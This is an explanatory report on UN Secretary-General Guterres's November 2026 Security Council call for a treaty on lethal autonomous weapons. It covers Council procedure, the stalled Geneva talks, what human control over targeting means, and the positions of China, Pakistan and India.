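# Guterres's call for a ban on "killer robots" at the UN Security Council, November 2026

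## The debate of 24 November 2026 and the terms it used

On 24 November 2026 the United Nations Security Council debated how new technologies are changing war and efforts to end it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told its members that "killer robots must have no place in our future". The UN's news service opened its coverage with that line, and *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (Global Issues, 2026) reprints that coverage. "Killer robot" is the campaigners' name for a lethal autonomous weapons system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision on each attack. Guterres wants states to negotiate a legally binding instrument on these weapons, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. Three days earlier, a conference in Geneva had postponed until 2028 the decision on whether to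 start negotiations.

Latvia held the Council's presidency that month for the first time. The presidency rotates monthly among the fifteen members in English alphabetical order, and the holder can add its own subjects to the programme. Ārlietu ministrija's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026), a Latvian foreign ministry announcement, lists two priorities for November: Ukraine, and the challenges and opportunities of new technologies. President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the technology debate himself, according to Valsts prezidenta kanceleja's *Valsts prezidents vada ANO Drošības padomes augsta līmeņa atklātās debates* (2026), a notice from the president's office.

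The Council held the debate, titled "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change", under "Maintenance of international peace and security", the agenda item it uses for broad themes. Lethal autonomous weapons were therefore one subject among several. Besides Guterres, the Council heard Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps the victims of war. *No weapon, technology or method of war* (Spoljaric, 2026) argued that the means and methods of war should not put the fighting beyond the limits of human control.

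### What an open debate can produce

Only the Council's fifteen members vote, and at many meetings few others speak. In an open debate, other states can also ask to speak. They take part without a vote under rule 37 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, while rule 39 covers UN officials and outside experts. Forty-one states joined one meeting under rule 37 in the autumn of 2025, according to the *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent research group in New York that follows the Council. Some states save time by sharing a speaker, and at that meeting Pakistan read a statement for all ten elected members.

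Before a debate, the presidency usually circulates a concept note, a short paper with background and questions for the speakers. One premise of the Latvian debate was that AI and other new technologies now spread around the world within months rather than decades, as stated in a UN document that the UN's news service cited for the meeting.

A debate of this kind can end without a formal result. The two main formal results are a resolution and a presidential statement. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and creates no new legal duties. Neither Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) nor the coverage in Global Issues mentions a resolution or a presidential statement from 24 November,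 though both reports were published that day.

The Council has much wider powers in this field than it usually uses. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) reviews the relevant articles of the UN Charter. Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, on behalf of all member states. Under Article 34 it may investigate any dispute or situation that might lead to international friction. Under Article 39 it may find that a threat to the peace exists, which allows it to take measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications, and military action under Article 42. None of these powers depends on the type of weapon. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

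Security Council Report also points out that a finding under Article 34 or Article 39 is more a political judgement than a legal one. The Council has treated public health emergencies as matters of peace and security. It could in principle treat the spread of autonomous weapons the same way, and then forbid their sale to a particular country or armed group. It could also impose duties on every state, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when resolution 1373 obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Each of these steps would need all five permanent members to vote in favour or abstain.

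Guterres can argue for a treaty, but as Secretary-General he cannot vote for one or open the negotiations. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organization's chief administrative officer, and Article 99 also lets him bring threats to the Security Council's attention. States would have to agree on a negotiating mandate (a formal decision to begin drafting) and then on a text. Each state would then decide whether to join, and the treaty would bind only those that did.

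Work on autonomous weapons has gone on mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties take decisions by consensus. Guterres has pressed those states for years, often with the ICRC. In October 2023 he and Spoljaric asked world leaders to open negotiations and finish them by 2026, an appeal that Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes at length. They tried again in August 2026, before the November meeting that was to decide whether treaty talks would begin, writing, "We urge states to seize this moment" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In Geneva around 100 countries pushed for negotiations but did not secure them. When Guterres addressed the Security Council, five weeks remained before the 2023 appeal's target date, and no talks were under way.

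### How the Council came to discuss AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the British presidency. Guterres also called for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026 at that meeting. Over the next two and a half years the subject came back in many forms, mostly because members chose it for their month as president or convened informal sessions. According to a running list from Security Council Report, South Korea organised an open debate on cybersecurity in June 2024, and Switzerland organised a briefing that October on anticipating the effects of scientific advances. The Council took up ransomware attacks on hospitals in November, and Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired a briefing on AI in December.

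Between these, Council members held Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings that any member can convene and that produce no decisions. The United States called one on commercial spyware in January 2025. Greece, with France among its partners, called one on safe and trustworthy AI in April, and Russia held one on low-orbit satellites at the end of the year.

The closest precedent for Latvia's debate took place on 24 September 2025, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on AI alone. The recording, transcribed by machine in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), runs for just over three hours. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that Guterres briefed the Council with two scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi. Guterres renewed his call for a ban, by 2026,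 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The UN's summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, reports that speakers described AI as a "double-edged sword", useful for development and possibly an existential threat in military hands. Almost any government can accept that description, which does not commit them to a rule.

Six months later, Security Council Report reviewed this record in its March study. It called the Council's engagement with technology "limited, fragmented, and politically contested" and concluded that the Council is "not yet wired for purpose". It blamed the small number of agreed texts on divisions among member states, above all the permanent five.

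The Swiss initiative of 2024 shows how far Council members have been able to agree. The Council adopted a presidential statement on 21 October that year, the day of the Swiss briefing, but attempts to build on it, for instance by having the Secretary-General report regularly on new technologies, failed. Members had agreed more easily in 2021, when they recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeepers. It is much easier to agree that better equipment helps the UN's own missions than to agree on limits for national armies.

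Security Council Report also found a more practical obstacle, which is that new technologies as a whole have no process comparable to the one for cybersecurity. Years of work in the UN General Assembly, where all member states sit, have given states shared cybersecurity norms to refer to. The Geneva talks deal with one class of weapon and other disarmament bodies with theirs, and Council members have no single analysis to work from. A technology's dangers may also become plain only after armies have deployed it at scale, when the dangers are harder to contain. The group's proposed remedies included an informal expert group on technology, peace and security.

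The Council had an informal expert group of its own within the year. The group first met on 18 November 2026, six days before Latvia's debate, according to Global Issues. Similar groups already exist for other themes, such as women, peace and security. They bring together specialists from the members' missions and the UN Secretariat, and they do not make decisions for the Council. At best, the new group could supply the common analysis that Security Council Report found missing.

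By then, technology had also entered the Council's work on older subjects. At a meeting on 11 September 2026 to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States, members were due to adopt the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Ambassadors mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026) notes that talks on the text had reportedly been tense, in part over new language on technology. On 29 October Greece organised an open debate on emerging technologies and maritime security, which covered the threats to shipping from cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks. Global Issues' *Can new technology keep the world’s sea lanes safe?* (2026) describes the same tools as possible protection for sailors and trade. The November debate was the second in four weeks at which the Council discussed machines that act on their own.

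### Who chooses the target

States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric offered a working definition: systems that "select targets and apply force without human intervention". It omits the word "lethal", so it would also cover a weapon that destroys a radar and hurts nobody. It does not mention AI either, so it would cover a weapon with quite simple electronics that fires at anything giving off a certain heat or radar signal, but not a very advanced AI model used in a war only to sort photographs.

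Much military AI falls between those examples, in decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. AI-enabled targeting is the wider term for any use of AI to find, rank or propose targets, whether a person or a machine then decides to attack.

A hypothetical attack shows the difference. An armed drone is circling over a road behind a front line when a truck appears, which may be carrying artillery shells or flour.

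Suppose an operator watching the video follows the truck for some minutes, sees soldiers load crates into it, decides that it is a military vehicle and steers the drone into it. A human chose the target, even if the drone holds itself steady in the wind and corrects its own course.

The operator may instead use software that scans the pictures from a dozen drones, compares the truck with thousands of earlier images and proposes it as a target, giving, say, an 87 per cent probability that it is a military vehicle. She sees a box around the truck and presses a key to approve the strike. The decision is still formally hers, but how much of it she really makes depends on whether she has the time, the information and the standing to refuse.

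In the last version, nobody looks at the truck. A commander launches the drone with an instruction to destroy military trucks inside a given area during the next hour. The drone finds the grey truck, classifies it and attacks. People chose the area, the hour and the type of target, but no person chose this truck. Only this version involves a lethal autonomous weapons system in the sense used above.

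Human control is the degree to which people understand, limit, supervise and can stop a weapon's use of force. That degree does not depend only on which of the three versions of the attack is used. A commander who sends the drone over empty desert for ten minutes, with a working recall button, may have more control than an operator who approves a new target on the screen every few seconds. States disagree about how much control is enough and whether a treaty should specify it.

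International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to all three versions. Distinction means that attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property, so they may not attack a truck carrying flour to a village bakery. Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. If the truck is carrying shells past a crowded bus stop, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage of destroying it, and must hold back if the harm would be excessive. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose a method and a moment that spare civilians, and to call off the strike if the facts turn out to be different.

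An operator who watches the truck herself can attempt all of this on the spot. One who approves a machine's proposal has to rely on a classification she may be unable to examine, since many advanced AI systems are "black boxes" whose outputs are hard to explain. Security Council Report lists this among the central concerns. The commander who launches the autonomous drone has the hardest task, because he must judge in advance that an attack would be lawful whatever trucks and bystanders the drone might meet in that hour. If someone wheels a stretcher up to the truck after launch, the strike will go ahead unless the machine detects the change or a person is still watching and can stop it.

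That does not settle the case against such weapons. Security Council Report also records that some states have suggested AI could help armies carry out these same duties, and a tired human operator with a poor video link makes mistakes too. The ICRC seeks bans on only two categories of autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest, which is much narrower than the slogan about killer robots suggests.

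The two phrases from Guterres's speech that drew most attention, on AI-enabled targeting and on killer robots, therefore refer to different things. His warning about targeting covers both software that marks targets for a human operator and drones that attack on their own. The treaty he asked for would deal with lethal autonomous weapons. Under the usual definition of these weapons, an army could comply fully and still let software pick every target, as long as a person pressed the key to fire.

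## What Guterres told the Council

Guterres told the Council about three risks that AI poses to peace and security. The first was its military use, where he discussed both AI-enabled targeting and killer robots. The second was the spread of AI-driven falsehoods, and the third was an uncontrolled race to build the technology.

Guterres began with the benefits of AI, saying it could help the UN's peacekeeping and political missions, according to *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Agency. Deeb (2026), in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, written for Syria's state news agency, adds that he thought AI could help mediators in peace talks reach more of the population. A mediator could, for instance, use software to translate and sort thousands of messages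 from villages that no envoy has time to visit. Guterres also said that more information does not always produce better decisions, and that technology cannot replace the trust between people that a settlement depends on.

### AI on the battlefield

Guterres said that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua didn't use quotation marks, so the English wording may not be exactly his. Anadolu quoted him, but in Turkish, and *deneme alanları* can mean either "proving grounds" or "testing grounds". In September 2025 he had told the Council that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds for AI-powered targeting and autonomy", according to the machine transcript published by the United Nations. Both times, he was telling ambassadors that armies try out their targeting software in live wars.

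He offered little evidence for this. He said algorithms reportedly shape more and more life-and-death decisions, from gathering intelligence to selecting targets. In the agencies' accounts, he named no war, army or weapon. Naming one would probably have meant accusing a member state, perhaps one on the Council.

Guterres also said these capabilities are within reach of armed groups as well as states, and can add to the risks in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about most of these problems. It could affect an armed group only indirectly, for example by requiring the states that join to control what they sell.

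He then said that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring and that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He had made a similar point in Geneva in July about computer chips designed for civilian use that end up on the battlefield, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). International law holds states and individuals responsible for unlawful attacks. After an ordinary air strike, an investigator can in principle trace the attack to the pilot, the officer who gave the order and the analyst who identified the building. If software proposed the building, the analyst can blame the model, the company can blame the army's data, and the officer can say that the system had passed its tests. Guterres had warned of this problem in a June 2025 report, which said that AI may "obfuscate the linearity of this process", as quoted in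 *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an explainer from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

Guterres then called killer robots, machines that select targets and take lives without human control, morally repugnant and politically unacceptable. These are separate claims. The moral claim does not depend on how well the machines work. Someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person will still believe it if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. For the same reason, the moral claim is unlikely to persuade a government that cares mainly about the number of dead civilians.

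The record is mixed on whether governments find these weapons politically unacceptable. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on them with 152 votes in favour, four against and 11 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The resolution affirmed that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war, but a state can support that and still develop them.

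### Falsehoods and the race for AI

On the second risk, Guterres argued that parties who cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace. Suppose two armies have stopped firing across a river, and a video appears of one side's guns hitting a school on the far bank. The video is fake, but monitors need a day to reach the school, and the commanders on that bank must decide before then whether to shoot back. Generative AI makes such a video cheap to produce. It also helps an army that really has shelled a school, because its spokesman can call the genuine footage a fake.

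Guterres said that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation, undermined trust in institutions and weakened social cohesion. He singled out attacks on women, which Deeb describes as attempts to silence female politicians, peacebuilders and leaders. The agencies report no figures or cases to support these claims. His broader claim is hard to test because polarisation and distrust were growing in many countries before generative AI existed, and AI is at most one cause among several.

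He asked people to meet face to face to defuse tensions and rebuild trust, and technology companies to detect disinformation campaigns that incite violence. He proposed no treaty or sanctions on this point. In September 2025 he had asked governments, platforms, the media and civil society to protect the integrity of information in conflicts, according to the United Nations.

The third risk was the broadest. Guterres said that commercial interests and rivalry between states were driving an uncontrolled race. He told the Council that AI needs energy, water, minerals and industrial capacity, and that the rush for critical minerals (metals that industries such as electronics depend on and that few places supply) and data centres' use of energy and water are already inflaming tensions in communities and between countries. A year earlier he had said that these pressures were "creating new drivers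 of tension", as the Indian news site Madhyamam reported. The newer claim is stronger, but the agencies again mention no particular dispute. "Tensions" can mean a town's quarrel with a company over its reservoir, which would be unlikely to reach the Security Council unless it turned violent, or a contest between two governments over a mine.

His other concern about the race was the concentration of power in a handful of countries and companies. Anadolu quotes him as saying that this concentration shapes political processes, feeds the growing commercialisation of war and deepens inequality within and between countries. He said most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures.

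He had made this argument at more length on 22 September, in what CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) describes as his last address to the General Assembly. He said that territory, industry and finance used to decide the balance of power, but that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly do so now. "This new power is highly-concentrated," he said, according to Moyo's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (2026). He said the main danger was the lack of accountability and oversight rather than the technology itself.

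### Five demands

Guterres made at least five demands in November, and different people would have to meet them.

His broadest principle was that humans keep control over every decision to kill. It applies to every army and armed group, and to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. In the reported passages, he did not say how much control is enough, so a government could endorse the principle without changing anything, by declaring that its existing procedures already meet it.

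His second demand was that states urgently start negotiating a treaty, which could close that gap by defining the control it requires. Deeb writes that he wanted an instrument "to prohibit" lethal autonomous weapons, while Xinhua mentions only an instrument "on" them. He was more exact in his video message to the Geneva conference eight days earlier, where Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* quotes him asking for an instrument to "regulate" autonomous weapons, with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

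Diplomats call this a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. For example, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might remain legal, with limits on where and for how long the crew may leave it switched on. A drone that hunts people by their body heat might be banned. Guterres and the ICRC had already asked for both prohibitions and restrictions in their joint appeal of October 2023. In Geneva, he did not ask for the total ban that some governments oppose.

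His third demand was addressed to the states with nuclear weapons. He said that as long as such weapons exist, the decision to use them must rest with humans alone. He had told the Council the same thing in 2025.

The fourth concerned the companies that build AI. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," Guterres said. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and he also called for common safety baselines for the most advanced AI systems. He focused more on manufacturers than he had in September 2025, when he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases where countries agreed on rules and built institutions (UN News, 2025).

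Aviation is a good precedent for civilian AI but a weaker one for weapons. An airliner needs a certificate before it may carry passengers, and after a crash independent investigators publish what went wrong. The government that would have to hold the maker of a targeting system to account is also the customer, and it has military reasons to keep failures secret. The people killed are usually across a front line, where the government's investigators may be unable or unwilling to go.

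The fifth demand was the only one the Council could meet by itself. Guterres told the Council that it has a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace and security. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. The United States and China lead in AI, and both hold a veto. Anadolu reports that he also spoke of a need for confidence-building measures. Such measures, for example a hotline between headquarters or advance notice of a test, make rivals less afraid of a surprise. States can take them without a treaty or an agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. The agencies do not report which measures he had in mind.

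### What became of the 2026 deadline

Guterres took office in January 2017 and that year warned the General Assembly about AI's effects on jobs, security and the fabric of society. In March 2018 he told a roundtable hosted by Japan's UN mission that issues once on the frontier had "moved rapidly to the front door" (*Remarks to Turtle Bay Security Roundtable*, Guterres, 2018). By the end of that year he had called machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant", a phrase he was still using in 2026.

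Guterres set the 2026 target for a treaty in July 2023, and the joint appeal repeated it in October. That July, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he also said generative AI had left him "shocked and impressed". Three and a half years was a short time to negotiate a treaty on weapons that states could not define, but it was not absurdly short. In 1996 and 1997, a group of willing states wrote the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in about a year, working outside the consensus-bound talks in Geneva.

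Guterres campaigned for a treaty while having to serve governments that did not want one. The 2023 resolution led to a report under his name. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarised states' submissions, including the potential benefits they saw in such weapons, "without prejudice to their individual positions". His speeches became more impatient. In December 2024 he told the Council that "every moment of delay" in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone (UN Geneva, 2024). In a 2025 message to consultations on autonomous weapons, he warned that "time is running out to take preventative action" (United Nations press release, 2025). That September he still held to his 2026 deadline for a treaty, which was at most fifteen months away.

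By July 2026 the date could no longer be met in practice. That month, Guterres spoke in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum in which all member states discuss how to govern AI. He said that machines that take a life without human control and judgment "must be banned by international law", as quoted by the American news site Common Dreams. OODA Loop's *‘Killer Robots’ Must Be Banned, U.N. Secretary-General Says* quotes another line: "Let us call them what they are: killer robots." Neither passage gives a year for the ban. In May 2025 he had used the official term, telling an informal meeting that there was "no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world", according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). His sentence to the Council in November 2026 was nearly the same, but it used the campaigners' term, "killer robots",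 instead of the diplomats' term.

Guterres's requests became smaller. In 2023 he wanted a finished treaty by a fixed date. On 16 November 2026 he asked the delegates in Geneva only to "move towards negotiating" one, which may have been the most he thought a consensus conference would accept. The conference did not accept it, and had already put off its decision by 24 November, when he asked states to launch negotiations urgently. Neither Xinhua nor Anadolu reports a new target date.

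Dropping the date made it harder for journalists and campaigners to say when governments have failed, since a government can agree for many years that a matter is urgent. Guterres could have named 2028, when the Geneva decision is due, but that might have looked like acceptance of the delay, and someone else would have had to defend the deadline.

### The search for a successor

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Council had not agreed on a replacement, so his position on autonomous weapons could not yet be compared with a successor's. The Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General. A recommendation, like a resolution, needs nine votes and no veto.

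On 30 November the Council held its tenth straw poll, an informal secret vote in which members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) cites leaked results that put Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, in the lead with 11 positive votes and four negative. Two of the negative votes came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight positive votes and five negative. Only one permanent member opposed her, whereas three had done so ten days earlier, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report.

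Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree on a successor. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, has said that the Council may have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats expect that a current under-secretary-general could run the organization as a caretaker. A caretaker would have little authority to press governments for a treaty that several do not want.

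The next Secretary-General will inherit the issue but will have no duty to campaign on it. If the next term starts on time, the 2028 decision in Geneva will fall in its second year. Under the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, candidates have to submit a vision statement and take part in webcast dialogues. Any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate, which gives candidates a reason to be careful about weapons that those members are developing. Guterres's own career suggests that a candidate can support a ban and still be appointed. He had called for one by the end of 2018, and the same five governments accepted him for a second term in 2021.

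## What member states said in the debate

China, Pakistan and India all said on 24 November that people should keep control of AI, or at least oversee it. News reports of the Chinese and Pakistani statements do not mention the treaty on autonomous weapons that Guterres had just asked for. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, argued for wider access to technology, and Pakistan's Syed Haider Shah focused on nuclear weapons. India's Harish Parvathaneni called for human oversight and suggested ways AI could help the UN.

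The comparison below covers only these three states. The research did not cover statements by the other four permanent members, most of the elected members, Ukraine, Israel, Brazil, Austria or the European Union. Their statements in Geneva are a poor substitute because the New York debate covered much more than weapons. President Rinkēvičs also spoke for Latvia. *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā* (Rinkēvičs, 2026) begins by thanking Guterres for his address, which does not reveal Latvia's view of a treaty.

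State news agencies wrote the fullest accounts. Xinhua published the Chinese one, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). The Associated Press of Pakistan supplied both Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026). Such agencies usually report the points their governments want known, but their reports are weaker evidence of what an ambassador left out, because a reporter may have cut a sentence about a treaty to save space.

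| State | A new binding treaty on autonomous weapons | What human control should mean | What the Council should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No position reported | AI must always stay under human control; no detail reported | No specific task reported; the UN should be the main channel for governing technology |
| Pakistan | No position reported | Human judgment and control from design to deployment; humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Establish guardrails, according to the news agency; wider issues belong in forums open to all states |
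| India | Unclear from the headlines and summaries of Indian coverage | Human judgement and oversight must remain central | No specific task in those headlines and summaries; AI could help the UN anticipate crises |

### Human control of what?

Fu made the broadest demand: he wanted all AI to stay under human control, which would cover chatbots as well as targeting systems. He called safety and controllability a minimum requirement and distinguished risks that come from within AI from risks that follow from its use. A model misreading a picture of a bus would be an example of the first, and an armed group using a working model to plan an attack would be an example of the second. Xinhua does not report who he thought should exercise the control, or at what point in an attack.

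Shah was much more specific about nuclear weapons. He wanted rules requiring humans to decide whether to use them and barring states from using AI to target another state's nuclear command, control and communications systems. These are the radars, satellites, bunkers and radio links a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order.

The first rule limits what a state does with its own weapons, and it already has some support. Guterres called for it at this meeting, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second rule limits what a state does to its enemy, and a state could break it while obeying the first. Suppose one country trains software to find another's mobile command vehicles in satellite images. The other country's leaders learn of this and fear that they could lose the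 ability to retaliate. They may then let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or plan to fire as soon as radar shows incoming missiles. Humans still make the launch decision in both countries, but war by mistake has become more likely.

It would be hard to check whether a state was keeping the second rule. Software that finds ordinary military trucks can probably find command vehicles too, and an outsider cannot easily tell which ones an army is looking for. Some headquarters also direct both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might consider such a headquarters a normal military target, while the defender sees a strike on it as the start of a nuclear attack. Shah's proposal would have to solve both problems to be more than a promise. Still, China, Pakistan and India all have nuclear weapons, so a promise from them would matter more than one from most other states.

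Pakistan's mission also called more generally for human judgment and control to remain central in the design, development and deployment of new technologies, in an online post reproduced by The Express Tribune. That principle would apply to the engineers who decide what a weapon can recognise, as well as to the commanders who use it.

India said that human oversight, international law and respect for national sovereignty must remain central, according to News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026). Webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026) adds human judgement to the list. "Oversight" can mean less than "control". An officer who watches an autonomous drone on a screen and can call it back oversees the attack even if she never approves the target. But diplomats do not always choose between the two words so carefully,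 so India's preference for "oversight" may not reflect a considered position.

None of these formulas rules out the danger that Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, described at the same meeting. According to Deeb, she warned that decision-support systems could produce large numbers of targeting decisions that violate international humanitarian law. This could happen even if a person approved every strike. Shah came closest to her concern when he said that AI in military operations leaves less time for human judgment in a crisis.

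### Time to think

Fu also said that the time between obtaining information and acting on it had become much shorter. He argued that the more urgent a situation is, the calmer governments need to be, so that diplomacy has time to work. Shah wanted military restraint and confidence-building measures to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Unlike China's approach, which depends on leaders behaving well under pressure, Pakistan's would have them agree on some procedures beforehand.

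Guterres had asked for such measures too. According to Geo News, one example he gave was direct channels of communication between rivals, which the Anadolu and Xinhua accounts of his speech don't mention. India and Pakistan already have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. In May 2025, after four days of fighting in which both sides used drones, the two officers spoke on it and agreed to stop firing.

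A hotline helps only if people have time to use it. For example, a surveillance drone might stray across a border in fog, and software on the other side might classify it as the first of a wave of attack drones and recommend a strike on the base it came from. An officer with twenty minutes to decide may learn from a call that the drone is lost, but the call would come too late if the army had let its software order the strike within seconds. To protect the time that Fu and Shah both wanted, states would have to agree on when their systems must wait for a person to decide, which is harder to negotiate than a hotline.

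### Early warning and peacekeeping

The debate also covered how technology could help the UN prevent and settle wars. An early version of the UN's live page, preserved in allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026), opened with AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation, then added that the Council was considering how new tools could strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping. A later version, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), replaced that addition with Guterres's line about killer robots.

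India's Parvathaneni said that AI-enabled analysis, satellite imagery and digital platforms could help the UN anticipate crises and respond more effectively, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). An early-warning system of this kind might compare satellite pictures of a district from week to week to find burnt houses or new trenches. It could combine these findings with food prices and online threats, then rank districts by the risk of fighting. An analyst would look at the highest-ranked districts first and decide whether to alert an envoy.

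Even an accurate system would raise many false alarms, because outbreaks of violence are rare. In a hypothetical example, ten of 1,000 districts will see serious fighting next month. The system flags nine of those ten, along with 5 per cent of the 990 peaceful districts. That makes nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is correct. This could still be very useful to an analyst, who would check about seven districts for each outbreak found instead of a hundred. But it would be a poor basis for sending troops or accusing a government of planning an attack.

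The UN also needs someone to act on a good warning. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told headquarters about hidden weapons and an informant's account of plans to kill Tutsis. Headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April. Better software would not have changed that decision. It might make a warning harder to dismiss if several independent kinds of data supported it, but the five permanent members could still disagree about how to respond.

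India's emphasis on sovereignty complicates early warning. The most useful warnings often concern what a government is doing, or failing to do, inside its own borders. Satellites can photograph a village without permission, but the UN would normally need the government's cooperation to conduct interviews, obtain phone records or fly a drone. A government that expects to be named in the warning has a reason to refuse. India could consistently support both sovereignty and early warning if states consented to the monitoring, but the system would then have the least information about some of the places where people most need warnings.

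Peacekeepers have more immediate uses for technology. In July Guterres published a review of UN peace operations that made closing their technology gap a priority, according to Global Issues. A photograph on the same page shows Pakistani peacekeepers patrolling near the site of a drone attack in Abyei, which both Sudan and South Sudan claim. A mission like theirs needs equipment to detect and stop small drones, as well as drones of its own. Since 2013 the UN has flown unarmed surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which can show a patrol what is over the next hill before it drives there. The pictures may also show where the host country's army is, so a mission has to decide who may see them and how to protect them from hackers.

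On mediation, China focused mainly on the risks. Fu wanted governments to stop false information and hate speech from disrupting peace processes. Guterres had also treated falsehoods as a threat to peace, but Fu added the more ambiguous aim of protecting social stability. A government can invoke that aim to remove a real video of a massacre as well as a fake one.

### Who gets the technology

Fu spent much of his speech on development. He argued that all countries share the security risks of new technology and should therefore share its benefits. He called for open and non-discriminatory trade and research, and for help for the global South to catch up by skipping stages of development. He also defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes.

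Fu asked states not to stretch the idea of national security too far, build technological barriers or encourage confrontation between blocs. He named no country in Xinhua's account, but the United States was probably the main target, since Beijing has used similar language for years against American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Washington says the limits are meant to keep those chips from strengthening China's armed forces. The same chips can train software that translates for a mediator and software that picks out targets, so allowing sales to every civilian buyer may also help an army.

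Fu also opposed using technological superiority to violate other countries' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs. He gave no example, so a government could read this as criticism of cyberattacks, satellite surveillance or foreign social media companies. Almost any state could agree with him by assuming the criticism applied to another country.

India was also concerned about who owns the technology, as reported in the Avenue Mail's *India Warns UN of Cyber Threats and Tech Monopoly* (2026). Guterres had likewise warned about power being concentrated in a handful of countries and companies. China would find it awkward to adopt this argument in full because it is one of those countries. An Indian company that wants access to advanced AI may have as much reason to worry about depending on a Chinese supplier as on an American one.

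The United States and China had already disagreed over AI rules at a separate Council meeting two months earlier. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke there, as did the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warned about systems that work independently of human control. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance. That disagreement helps to explain why Fu again wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, but it doesn't show what the American delegate told the Council in November.

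### Terrorists and hackers

China's Fu wanted states to prevent terrorist and extremist groups from operating with the help of new technology. India warned of the same danger and called for vigilance against hacking during conflicts, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026). A hacker who gets into a hospital's systems can harm patients without any weapon, and one who alters an army's data could cause its targeting software to propose the wrong building.

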